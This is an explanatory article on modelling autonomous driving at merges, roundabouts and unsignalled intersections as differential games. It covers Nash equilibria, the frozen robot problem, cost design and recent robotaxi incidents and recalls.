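# Autonomous driving as a differential game at merges, roundabouts and unsignalled intersections

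## What is a differential game, and why model traffic as one?

A differential game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act continuously on a shared system, each pursuing their own objective. Differential equations describe how the system responds to their actions. The theory grew out of military pursuit problems in the 1950s. Roboticists now use it to plan the motion of self-driving cars at motorway merges, roundabouts and intersections without traffic lights, where drivers have to settle among themselves who goes first.

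A car is coming down a motorway ramp beside another car in the nearest lane, both doing 20 metres per second. The ramp ends in 150 metres. If the motorway driver eases off, the ramp driver does best to accelerate and merge ahead. If the motorway driver holds speed, the ramp driver does better to drop back and merge behind. But easing off only makes sense for the motorway driver if the ramp driver is going to use the gap. We cannot work out either driver's best move first, because each depends on the other.

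### The parts of the game

The players are the two drivers, or a driver and a planning program if one of the cars is autonomous. The state is a list of numbers describing the scene at one instant. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, requires it to contain enough information to predict the system's future when the future inputs are known. Four numbers are usually enough for each car: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The state of the merge therefore has eight numbers.

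A control is what a player chooses at each instant. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, give each driver two controls, the curvature of the path $\kappa$ (in effect, steering) and the acceleration $a$. A car at position $(p_x, p_y)$ with heading $\theta$ and speed $v$ then moves according to

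$$(\dot p_x,\, \dot p_y) = v\,(\cos\theta,\, \sin\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = \kappa v, \qquad \dot v = a.$$

The dots mean rates of change. The car travels in the direction it points, turns faster the more sharply it steers and the faster it goes, and gains speed at the rate $a$. These differential equations give the game its name. Neither car's equations involve the other car, so the two are mechanically independent and are linked only through the cost.

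Player $i$'s cost adds up a running charge $g_i$ over the period from now to some horizon $T$:

$$J_i = \int_0^T g_i(t, x(t), u_1(t), u_2(t))\,dt,$$

where $x$ is the state and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two players' controls. For the ramp driver, $g_i$ might charge for travelling below the preferred speed, for hard braking and sharp steering, for straying from the lane, and for being close to the other car. That last item depends on where the motorway driver goes, which is why the ramp driver can't minimise $J_1$ alone.

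A strategy is a rule that produces a player's controls. In the formulation that Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, use, it takes the time and the current state and returns a control: so much throttle if the gap looks like this, so much less if it looks like that. A best response is the strategy that costs a player least when the other player's strategy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*)$ in which each is a best response to the other:

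$$J_1(\gamma_1^*,\gamma_2^*) \le J_1(\gamma_1,\gamma_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\gamma_1^*,\gamma_2^*) \le J_2(\gamma_1^*,\gamma_2)$$

for every alternative $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. With more players there is one such line for each.

In one possible equilibrium at the merge, the motorway driver lifts off the accelerator for a second while the ramp driver speeds up and enters ten metres ahead. Neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, given what the other is doing. Starr warns against calling a Nash solution "optimal", because the players could almost always all lower their costs by acting together. The definition also doesn't describe how drivers think. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves, without claiming that drivers solve games.

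### What continuous motion adds

One could model the same merge much more simply as a single choice between "go" and "yield". The costs below are invented for illustration, and the ramp driver's cost comes first in each cell.

| | Motorway driver yields | Motorway driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp driver goes** | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |
| **Ramp driver yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |

If the ramp driver and the motorway driver both go, they crash, and if both yield, they waste time. The two cells in which one driver goes and the other yields are equilibria. Each driver prefers a different one, but both prefer either to a crash. According to *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, most game models of lane changing have this form, with two players, two choices each, and full knowledge of the costs.

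The table shows who goes first but not how the cars move. "Yields" covers both briefly easing off the accelerator and making an emergency stop, which affect the car behind very differently. As Khakpour and colleagues point out, a model of this kind has to take the actual trajectories from another source, such as a separate car-following rule. In a differential game, the players choose steering and acceleration rather than whether to yield, and their motion determines the order of passage.

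Drivers also have time to adjust to each other during an interaction. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, extracted interactions between pairs of vehicles from six datasets of real traffic and found median durations between 2.2 and 3.5 seconds, depending on the dataset. In merges from one of those datasets, INTERACTION, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other 59% of the time and one after the other 37% of the time. Neither a one-off simultaneous choice nor strict turn-taking describes both groups well. A continuous model allows for both, though it is far harder to solve than a table with four cells.

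### From pursuit to merging

The first differential games were about players with exactly opposite goals. Rufus Isaacs was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, which then worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. According to MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, people in early discussions at RAND kept proposing guidance schemes for a missile chasing an aircraft, then rejecting them because someone could always think of a manoeuvre that beat them. Isaacs concluded that the best pursuit and the best evasion had to be found together. His first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a game in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot.

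Colleagues found Isaacs's work on differential games "too hard" or "not rigorous", and a journal rejected it. Isaacs worked on the formal definition in *Differential Games II* (1954), but according to Breitner's *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book in 1965.

Isaacs's pursuit games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single number measures the outcome, and one player tries to raise it while the other tries to lower it. Starr lists some of the ways this simplifies the mathematics: if a zero-sum game has several equilibria, they all give the same outcome, the players can combine strategies from different equilibria without doing worse, and nobody gains by announcing a plan in advance.

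Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, dropped the restriction and allowed any number of players, each with a separate cost. They found it was "no longer obvious" what a solution should be. Without the restriction, equilibria can differ in cost, as the two in the table do, and if each driver aims for a different one, they end up in a cell that neither wanted. Starr and Ho also reworked an older pursuit problem with costs that were no longer exact opposites, and found that pursuer and evader could negotiate outcomes better for both than the usual solution. Their interest was partly economic, and one application they proposed was the dividend policy of competing firms.

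Traffic is one of these general-sum games (the current name for nonzero-sum). Both drivers at the merge lose if they collide or if they brake and wait for each other. They disagree about who gives up a second or two. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) rejects the zero-sum model of merging and crossing because both sides can benefit. Drivers also use their indicators all day and mostly benefit from doing so, whereas in a zero-sum game it would be useless or harmful to tell the other side what one is about to do.

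The kind of game a planner assumes affects how the car drives. In a zero-sum version of the merge, the motorway driver would accept a crash in order to raise the ramp driver's cost. A car that planned against such an opponent would be so cautious that it would hardly ever get onto the motorway. At the opposite extreme, all players have the same cost. Starr observes that, if they also share the same information, the game is a single minimisation problem with several sets of controls. This might suit a fleet of cars under a single controller, but unrelated drivers at a merge don't share a cost.

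Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, applied this kind of game to motorway merging. Many earlier studies had looked only at how motorway traffic affects the merging car. Kita noted that the merging car also affects motorway traffic, because drivers in the lane beside the ramp often give way by moving over to the next lane. The model is a two-person, non-zero-sum, non-cooperative game in which each driver forecasts the other's action and picks the best reply. Kita applied it to videotaped traffic at a merging section. Like the table above, the model describes choices between actions. Its purpose was to explain what human drivers do, and games were used to control cars only later, for a different reason.

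### Predicting first, and the frozen robot

A self-driving car's software is usually built as a pipeline, an approach called predict-then-plan. One module forecasts where the surrounding vehicles will go, and a second plans a path around those forecasts. The second module treats the other vehicles as "unalterable moving obstacles", as *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) puts it. The advantage is that fixing the other cars' motions leaves only one player, and engineers have fast, well-understood methods for one-player problems.

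Other drivers' motions are not fixed, because they react to what the car does. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe two ways a planner can fail if it ignores this. It can't find a manoeuvre that works only because others will react to it, such as edging into a gap that is slightly too small. It can also rely on a forecast that a pedestrian will get out of the way, when the pedestrian's movement depends on what the car does.

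Roboticists call the first failure the "freezing robot problem" or, equally often, the "frozen robot problem". Trautman and Krause (2010) named it in *Unfreezing the robot*, a study of robots moving through crowds. They found that once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or takes an unnecessary detour.

Better forecasts of where people will walk help a robot plan a path through a crowd, but only up to a point. If a program assumes that people keep walking at their present velocity, plus some random error, the region where each person might be grows with every step ahead until the regions cover the whole floor. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that even perfect forecasts don't solve the problem. Suppose the planner knows exactly where each of $n$ people will walk, and a path's cost is its length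 plus penalties for collisions. As $n$ grows in a room of fixed size, the $n$ tracks leave less and less free floor, and the cost of even the best path rises without limit. Adding uncertainty to the forecasts can only make this worse.

People get through such crowds because others make room for them. Three friends walking shoulder to shoulder will move apart to let someone through, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed has to go around all three. In one of Trautman's cafeteria runs, the robot hit a wall while trying to keep clear of people.

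The same impasse can arise at a merge with far fewer players, since a lane has only one dimension to fill. Khakpour and colleagues have each driver aim for a gap of 2 metres plus 1.9 seconds of travel, a headway they measured in Washington, D.C. At 10 metres per second, that comes to 21 metres. A merging car 4.5 metres long that wants the same gap in front and behind needs an opening of 46.5 metres, and a steady stream of drivers who keep 21 metres apart never contains one. If the car's planner forecasts that the stream will continue unchanged, the car waits at the end of the ramp indefinitely. The planner could accept tighter gaps, but somewhat denser traffic would bring the problem back. In reality, a driver would probably ease off and create an opening. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) makes the same point about roundabouts, where a planner that ignores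 other drivers' yielding may never get in.

Trautman's argument is about dense crowds, and he grants that better individual forecasts are enough in sparser ones. Predict-then-plan will likewise do fine on a quiet road, so *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) goes too far in calling the problem inevitable for planners that work from fixed predictions.

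Trautman's own remedy for the frozen robot was a joint probability distribution over the paths of the robot and the people, rather than a game. It gave more weight to combinations in which everybody avoids everybody else, and he tested it in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. In a study of 488 runs, a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. This is good evidence for modelling mutual adjustment, at least among pedestrians, but not for equilibrium in particular. The 2026 paper that calls freezing inevitable takes another approach, feeding the car's own candidate plans into a learned model that predicts how others would react.

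A game model specifies who adjusts to whom. Trautman rejected the idea of fixing the frozen robot by assuming that everyone will make way for it, because this would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous machine. Fisac and colleagues similarly criticised earlier planners for cars, which treated the human driver as a pure follower who accommodates whatever the autonomous car does, because they could make the car undesirably aggressive. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's plan has to be a best response to the other's, so neither side can assume that the other will accommodate whatever it does. How aggressively the car drives then depends largely on the cost function its designers choose, which can include other people's comfort and safety.

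### Planning a few seconds at a time

Nearly all methods in this field use receding-horizon planning, and none solves the whole drive as one game. The car measures the current state, computes a plan for the next few seconds, carries out only the first part, and then repeats the process. Each plan may be a fixed schedule of steering and acceleration, but the car still responds to events because every new plan starts from the latest measured state.

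A car that plans by computing an equilibrium has to solve a new game at every step, so its solver must be fast. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second from a cold start. In a collision-avoidance test on real hardware, they needed less than 50 milliseconds per replanning step.

The length of the horizon is a compromise. The calculation ignores anything after $T$, so a car that plans one second ahead on a long ramp will keep cruising towards the end of it. Fisac and colleagues say that detailed planners often look only about a second ahead, which is too short for most negotiations between drivers. To look further ahead, they solved a second, cruder game over five seconds, with simplified vehicle motion, and used its result to score the states in which the detailed half-second plan could end.

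Replanning alone does not unfreeze a robot. Trautman's proof also covers receding-horizon planners, because each new forecast is still fixed regardless of what the robot plans. In a game, replanning corrects for a player who departs from the computed equilibrium. If the motorway driver does not ease off, the next game starts with the gap already closing, and its solution may well be for the ramp car to merge behind. But the new game uses the same cost functions, so unless the planner also revises its estimate of the motorway driver's priorities, it will keep predicting that the driver will yield whenever the old cost functions imply it.

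## What makes merges, roundabouts and unsignalled intersections hard?

Priority rules only partly settle who goes first at merges, roundabouts and unsignalled intersections. Drivers have to work out the rest in a few seconds, mostly by how they move.

### Conflict points and time margins

Traffic engineers begin with conflict points, the places where two permitted paths meet. Two paths can merge into one, split from one, or cross. For roads with one lane in each direction, the counts are:

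| Layout | Merging | Diverging | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway ramp | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout with four arms | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Crossroads with four arms | 8 | 8 | 16 |

At a crossroads, drivers from each arm can turn left, turn right or go straight on, so each entry and each exit carries three streams of traffic, and many of these streams cross in the middle. A roundabout has no crossing points because all traffic goes round it in the same direction. Collisions there tend to happen at a shallow angle instead of side-on.

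Two cars can safely use the same conflict point a minute apart. Engineers therefore measure post-encroachment time, which is the time between the first vehicle's rear leaving the conflict point and the next vehicle's front reaching it.

Suppose a car leaves a conflict point and the next car in the same lane will get there five seconds later. A third car enters between them, reaching the point 1.5 seconds after the first car has left and taking 1.7 seconds to clear it. The post-encroachment times are then 1.5 seconds in front of the entering car and 1.8 seconds behind it. The entering car occupies the point for about a third of the five-second gap, which leaves only 3.3 seconds for the two margins combined.

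Anyone with a recording of the cars' positions can compute this number without guessing what the drivers meant to do. But it doesn't show how the margin came about. The same 1.5 seconds can result from two drivers adjusting smoothly to each other or from one cutting in while the other brakes hard. So a comfortable margin doesn't prove that the encounter went well, though a low one is a warning sign.

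The recordings come from datasets such as the *INTERACTION Dataset* (2019). It covers ramp merges, roundabouts with yield or stop signs, and intersections with one-way, two-way and all-way stops, in places with different driving cultures.

### Merges

A ramp has only one conflict point, but the drivers choose where it is, because the merging car can move across anywhere the two lanes run side by side. In most countries the merging driver has to give way, but motorway drivers often make room, as Kita observed, and in slow traffic cars from the two lanes tend to alternate.

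A merge is unusual because the lane ends. A driver travelling at 20 metres per second with 150 metres of ramp left will reach the end in 7.5 seconds. Braking firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 67 metres to stop, so the driver has about four seconds to decide whether to stop.

Stopping at the end of a ramp is also a poor outcome because it makes the next attempt to merge harder, whereas waiting at most junctions only delays the driver. A car that accelerates from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared needs ten seconds to reach 20 metres per second, and in that time a car behind it travelling at that speed gains 100 metres on it. A driver who would have merged at full speed 40 metres ahead of the next car therefore needs well over 100 metres after stopping, unless the car behind slows down.

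Only a few vehicles matter at once in a merge, usually the merging car and the motorway cars on either side of the gap. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025), a survey of the field, describes the typical merge as an encounter with a single nearby car. The merging car has to estimate whether that car's driver will yield.

The evidence for that estimate builds up slowly. Suppose the motorway driver decides to yield and slows by 1 metre per second each second. After one second, the gap has grown by half a metre, which the merging driver can hardly see. The gap takes three seconds to grow by 4.5 metres, the length of one car, and that is roughly as long as a typical interaction in the data of Li and colleagues. So the merging driver either commits on slight evidence or moves first and watches how the other driver responds. Indicators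 help, and so does matching the speed of the gap one wants. Drivers also use their position in the lane. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan mentions riding along the lane marking to announce an aggressive merge.

### Roundabouts

Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, describe a roundabout as a merge followed by a "de-merge". A car joins the ring, travels round it (anticlockwise in the United States) and leaves. Cars already in the ring normally have priority. This rule is clear, and a driver at the entry, unlike one on a ramp, can wait as long as necessary, but the driver often doesn't know which cars to wait for.

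A driver waiting to enter a roundabout has to judge whether an approaching car will leave at the exit just before the entry or stay in the ring and pass in front. If the car leaves, the driver could have gone already. If the exit is 15 metres before the entry and the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the driver finds out for certain less than two seconds before the car would arrive. A driver who always waits for certainty loses those two seconds of a gap that may last only four or five. So drivers guess from the indicator, the car's speed and whether it is drifting outwards, all of which can mislead. Lin and Tian note that drivers in the ring may speed up, slow down or change lanes without clear signalling.

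At a roundabout, a driver who misses one gap has to guess where the next car will exit. Once in the ring, the driver has priority over those waiting at the next entry, who must now guess where that driver will exit. Lin and Tian therefore treat a roundabout as a repeated game in which the set of interacting vehicles keeps changing. In a two-lane roundabout, drivers also choose between a longer, safer path on the outside and a shorter one on the inside among faster cars.

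A busy roundabout may hold a dozen cars, but no driver deals with all of them. *Multi-Vehicle Control in Roundabouts using Decentralized Game-Theoretic Planning* (Jamgochian, Menda and Kochenderfer, 2022) simulates a roundabout using real arrival times and paths from the INTERACTION recordings. Its simulated drivers notice only cars within 20 metres and within 120 degrees to either side of straight ahead. Two drivers who notice each other negotiate. If only one notices the other, that driver plans around a forecast of the other car's motion. Predict-then-plan is the right approach in that case, because the other driver won't adjust to a car they haven't seen.

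Jamgochian and colleagues also tried giving every car a simple car-following rule. Traffic flowed for the first few hundred frames, then slowed as more cars arrived and eventually stopped. They had adapted the rule from single-lane driving, so its failure is weak evidence against simple rules in general. But real roundabouts can also lock up when a queue stretches back round the ring and blocks the exits, because the ring then can't empty.

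### Unsignalled intersections

At a crossroads without lights, priority depends on the signs. If only one of the roads has stop or yield signs, its drivers wait for a gap in the traffic on the other. At an American all-way stop, cars go in order of arrival, and when two arrive together the one on the right goes first. With no signs, the usual rule in the United States and much of continental Europe is to yield to traffic from the right.

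Where a minor road meets a major one, traffic on the major road has priority, and a driver on the minor road has to wait for a long enough gap. Suppose a car must travel 16 metres from the stop line to clear the far lane. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it takes four seconds, during which a car on the major road at 50 kilometres per hour covers 56 metres. With a one-second safety margin, the driver needs a gap of five seconds. In dense traffic, that may mean waiting until somebody turns off or slows down.

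At all-way stops and unmarked crossroads, the rules can leave the order undecided. Four cars may arrive at an all-way stop within a second of one another, and the drivers may disagree about who was first. If a car is waiting on every arm of an unmarked crossroads where drivers must yield to the right, all four should wait. If the cars go one at a time, there are 24 possible orders, and any of them would work as long as the drivers settle on the same one. Game theorists call this the problem of multiple equilibria. Until the drivers agree, they may all wait, or two may lose patience at the same moment, start, see each other and stop again.

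At an unsignalled intersection, there is often no clear rule about who goes first, so drivers have to judge each other's intentions mostly from movement. Lin and Tian give creeping forward and hesitating as examples, but both are ambiguous. A driver who creeps forward may be claiming the next turn or trying to see past a parked van, and one who hesitates may be yielding or looking at a map. Misreading these signals matters more than at a roundabout because the paths cross directly and the timing has to be more exact.

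The signals also come late. Tian and colleagues modelled conservative and aggressive drivers, and noted that both types may choose the same action when two cars are far apart. The other driver's behaviour reveals their type only when the cars are close enough to affect each other, and by then much of the time to respond has passed.

Almost 40% of US car crashes are related to intersections, according to a figure Tian and colleagues cite. The figure dates from 2018 or earlier and includes intersections with traffic lights. It is a reason to care about junctions in general, but it doesn't show how many crashes began with two drivers misjudging each other.

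### Robotaxi incidents

A robotaxi that stalls or crashes at a junction may have misjudged another driver, but it may also have failed to recognise something or been waiting for instructions from a remote operator.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, turning signalled intersections into unsignalled ones. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding and waits for the answer. From about 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service just before 6 p.m.

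In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, so somebody had to retrieve a car at most 63 times. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion and excludes stops of under two minutes, so it is a poor measure of how often a Waymo blocked an intersection.

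This was mainly a failure of remote support. Waymo is not a neutral source, but the timing it gives fits that explanation. By its account, the cars had handled dark signals without notable trouble since noon, and the stalls coincided with the backlog of requests. The stalls are still relevant to negotiation, because companies generally program automated cars to stop when unsure (Fortune, 2025), and at a four-way stop other drivers can easily take a stationary car to be yielding. They then go, and the car loses its turn. Waymo has since made it possible to mark a whole district as blacked out, so that its cars have more context and ask for confirmation less often.

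A crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 is a much clearer case of misreading another driver. A car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep moving forward. The car stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided, without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the defect to an "inaccurately confident prediction", made at speeds above 40 miles per hour, that a car in this position will pull out. The software could then plan a path based on that prediction and be unable to respond in time if it was wrong. Zoox updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

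The other driver stopped because the robotaxi was coming, and a forecast that treats the driver's path as independent of the robotaxi is liable to miss such a reaction. But the defect Zoox describes is overconfidence. A forecast that allowed for both stopping and going until the car had clearly done one or the other might have prevented the crash without any game theory.

The closest case at a merge involves a smaller company, Avride. In August 2026 it recalled software on 223 vehicles that, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), may "change lanes, merge, or veer left or right without yielding". When NHTSA opened its investigation in May, it listed 16 crashes, one of them with an injury, and described the issue as one of "competence and assertiveness". Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) puts the number of incidents behind the investigation at 21. A car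 that merges into its neighbour has either failed to notice it or expected it to make room, and the crash alone doesn't show which. Some of Avride's problems can't have involved negotiation, because NHTSA's notice also covers cars that failed to avoid objects in the road.

Excessive caution can also contribute to collisions. In March 2025 Zoox filed another recall, for software that may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA concluded that hard braking by Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist).

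Waymo's freeway troubles in 2026 had more to do with recognising the road than with negotiating with other drivers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from July, concerns cars that drove at speed into construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company paused freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan groups that second problem with the way people wave each other through at stop signs, as part of the social side of driving. But these are different tasks, because drivers who wave at each other are still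 working out who goes first, whereas a police officer directing traffic has already decided and the car only has to understand the instruction.

An incident at a roundabout or a ramp may have nothing to do with other drivers. In electrive's *Waymo robotaxi caught endlessly circling a roundabout* (2024), the empty car was already in the ring, so it no longer had to find a gap to enter. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't cleared to use, where it stopped 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Four cars came off the ramp and got round it before a fifth ran into trouble.

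Of these cases, the Las Vegas crash comes closest to the problem a game model addresses. The robotaxi had no direct access to the other driver's plan. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that automated cars normally have to infer what others intend from their motion, the context and the traffic rules. A model of these scenes therefore needs to treat intentions as unknown and revise its estimate of them as the cars move. It has to let each driver's motion affect the other's, and it can't assume who will go first while the drivers are still working that out. It also has to produce a plan in time to be useful in an encounter that may be over in three seconds.

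## How is a traffic scene written as a game?

To write a traffic scene as a game, a modeller chooses the players, describes how each can move, and gives each a cost function that depends partly on what the others do.

### Motion and time steps

The equations of motion given earlier let a driver choose the curvature $\kappa$ of the path directly. The bicycle model is a little closer to a real car. It treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel a distance $L$ apart. If the front wheel points at an angle $\varphi$ to the car's body, then $\kappa = \tan\varphi / L$ and the heading changes at the rate

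$$\dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\varphi}{L}.$$

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also put $\varphi$ into the state and let the driver choose how fast it changes, so the wheels can't jump from one angle to another. In their simulated intersection, each of the two cars has five state variables and the pedestrian has four, for a total of 14.

A unicycle model is even simpler because the player chooses the turning rate $\dot\theta$ directly. But it allows the car to turn on the spot, which a real car can't do, so it is least accurate at the very low speeds of an intersection.

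Each control has limits. Khakpour and colleagues allow accelerations from −6 to 3.5 metres per second squared and curvatures up to 0.25 per metre, which corresponds to a turn with a radius of 4 metres. Drivers don't take such tight turns at speed, so the game also penalises sideways acceleration, $v^2\kappa$, above 4 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the penalty applies to turns tighter than 25 metres in radius.

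A computer can't choose a separate control for every instant. Programs therefore divide the horizon into short steps of length $\Delta t$ and update the state from one to the next:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, f(x_k, u_k),$$

where $f$ stands for the right-hand sides of the equations of motion. With a five-second horizon and steps of 0.1 seconds, each car has 50 accelerations and 50 steering values to choose, so three cars have 300 unknowns between them.

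### The cost

Besides the running charge $g_i$, a player's cost usually includes a terminal part $\psi_i$:

$$J_i = \psi_i(x(T)) + \int_0^T g_i\,dt.$$

The running charge $g_i$ is a weighted sum of terms like these:

| Term | What it charges for | Effect of a larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| $w_v\,(v_i - v_i^{\text{ref}})^2$ | Driving faster or slower than preferred | The driver gives up speed less readily |
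| $w_\ell\, e_i^2$ | Distance $e_i$ from the lane centre | The driver swerves less to avoid others |
| $w_a\, a_i^2 + w_\kappa\,(v_i^2\kappa_i)^2$ | Braking, accelerating and cornering | The driver adjusts earlier and more gently |
| $w_p \max(0,\, d_0 - \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert)^2$ | Being closer than $d_0$ to player $j$ | The driver makes more room |

The weights set the trade-off between keeping speed and keeping distance. If $w_v$ and $w_p$ are both 1, driving 2 metres per second too slowly adds a penalty of 4 per second, and so does being 2 metres inside the threshold distance $d_0$. If $w_p$ is 4 instead, avoiding the same intrusion justifies driving up to 4 metres per second too slowly.

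Because the errors are squared, small ones add almost nothing to the penalty and large ones add a great deal. A driver who is standing still but wants to travel at 10 metres per second incurs a penalty of 100 per second, and would set off abruptly to reduce it. Khakpour and colleagues avoid this by raising the reference speed gradually from the car's current speed, by 0.5 metres per second each second.

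The terminal cost $\psi_i$ compensates for the plan stopping at $T$. It typically penalises finishing far from the destination, or with the wrong speed or heading.

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021) describe the proximity term in *ALGAMES* as a penalty on cars being close, but the printed formula has the subtraction reversed, which would penalize them for being far apart.

Distance alone is a crude measure of danger. A car passing safely 3 metres away in the next lane is less dangerous than one 30 metres away on a collision course. For lane changing, *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the proximity penalty by a factor that falls almost to zero once two cars are a lane apart. For crossing traffic, Khakpour and colleagues project both cars forward at their planned velocities by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds and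 penalise how close together they would be. To allow for slow reactions, they base each driver's penalties for following and crossing on where the other car was up to 3 seconds earlier.

### Penalties and shared constraints

The proximity term couples the players through a penalty. The alternative is a constraint that both must respect, for instance that their cars' centres stay at least $2r$ apart at every step:

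$$\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \ge 2r.$$

To see why the choice matters, suppose two drivers would reach a conflict point at the same moment and need to be 2 seconds apart. They have settled that the motorway driver goes first, so the motorway driver can arrive $m$ seconds early and the ramp driver $r$ seconds late. Each driver's penalty is the square of their own adjustment.

With a penalty, the motorway driver's cost is $m^2 + w\max(0,\, 2 - m - r)^2$, and the ramp driver's is the same with $r^2$ in place of $m^2$. This game has a single equilibrium, in which each driver adjusts by $2w/(1+2w)$ seconds. If the penalty weight $w$ is 10, each adjusts by 0.95 seconds, which leaves them 1.90 seconds apart, slightly less than the 2 seconds they need. A larger $w$ brings the gap closer to 2 seconds but never reaches it. If the drivers have different weights, their adjustments are in the same ratio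 as the weights, so a driver with twice the other's weight adjusts by twice as much.

With a constraint, $m + r$ must be at least 2. If the ramp driver gives up half a second, the motorway driver does best by giving up 1.5, and the ramp driver then can't give up any less without breaking the constraint. This split is therefore an equilibrium, as is every other split that adds up to 2 seconds, including those in which one driver does all the adjusting.

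This second game is a generalised Nash problem because, under the shared constraint, the other players' choices affect which plans a player is allowed, as well as how good each plan is for that player. In an ordinary game, each player's set of allowed plans is fixed. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching alone to another allowed plan.

The same freedom appears in full-size problems. Le Cleac'h and colleagues took an equilibrium between three cars with 17 active collision constraints and found they could shift it gradually while it remained an equilibrium. The two main directions of change each favoured one car over the others. Their program looks for an equilibrium in which players who share a constraint have the same Lagrange multiplier for it, which in the example above would mean one second each.

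Penalties avoid much of this ambiguity, but they discourage collisions without ruling them out. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues simulated three people changing places in a narrow hallway, each penalised for coming within a metre of another. In five of 500 solutions, people came within half a metre of each other. Khakpour and colleagues simulated conflicts tighter than any in their recordings, and 43% ended in a collision. They eliminated the collisions by resetting two other weights and replacing the penalty for contact with one that was 100 times heavier and followed the cars' rectangular outlines. However, a penalty this heavy makes the game slower to solve.

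### Three cars at a ramp

Le Cleac'h and colleagues model a ramp merge with two cars on the main road and one on the ramp. They use the unicycle model and treat each car as a circle of radius $r$, so the collision constraint is the one above. Another constraint keeps each circle inside the road's edges. Each car's objective function penalizes control effort, distance from a desired final state and closeness to other cars, so the cars are coupled through their objectives as well as through the collision constraint.

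The cost function has no term for merging. The ramp driver moves over because the road narrows and the desired final state is in the other lane. That final state also places the ramp car between the other two, so the modellers have partly chosen the order in advance. The game still determines how much each driver speeds up or slows down to make that order possible.

### Local games at a roundabout

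Jamgochian and colleagues simplify the motion much further for their roundabout. Each car keeps to its recorded path, and its driver chooses only the acceleration, so a car is described by its distance along the path and its speed. The cost has two terms, one for missing the target speed and one for acceleration, and a shared constraint keeps the cars apart. The game covers the next four seconds in steps of 0.2 seconds.

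The traffic is divided into separate games according to which cars each driver notices. An arrow runs from each car to every car its driver notices, and two cars belong to the same game if the arrows lead from each one to the other, directly or through other cars. If A notices B, B notices C and C notices A, all three play in the same game, even though no two of them notice each other. Cars outside the game are forecast to move at constant speed.

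Jamgochian and colleagues compared these local games with a single game for all the cars and with their adapted car-following rule, in five simulations of 100 seconds each:

| | Car-following rule | One game for all | Local games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 seconds | 55.8 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Average shortfall below target speed (m/s) | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
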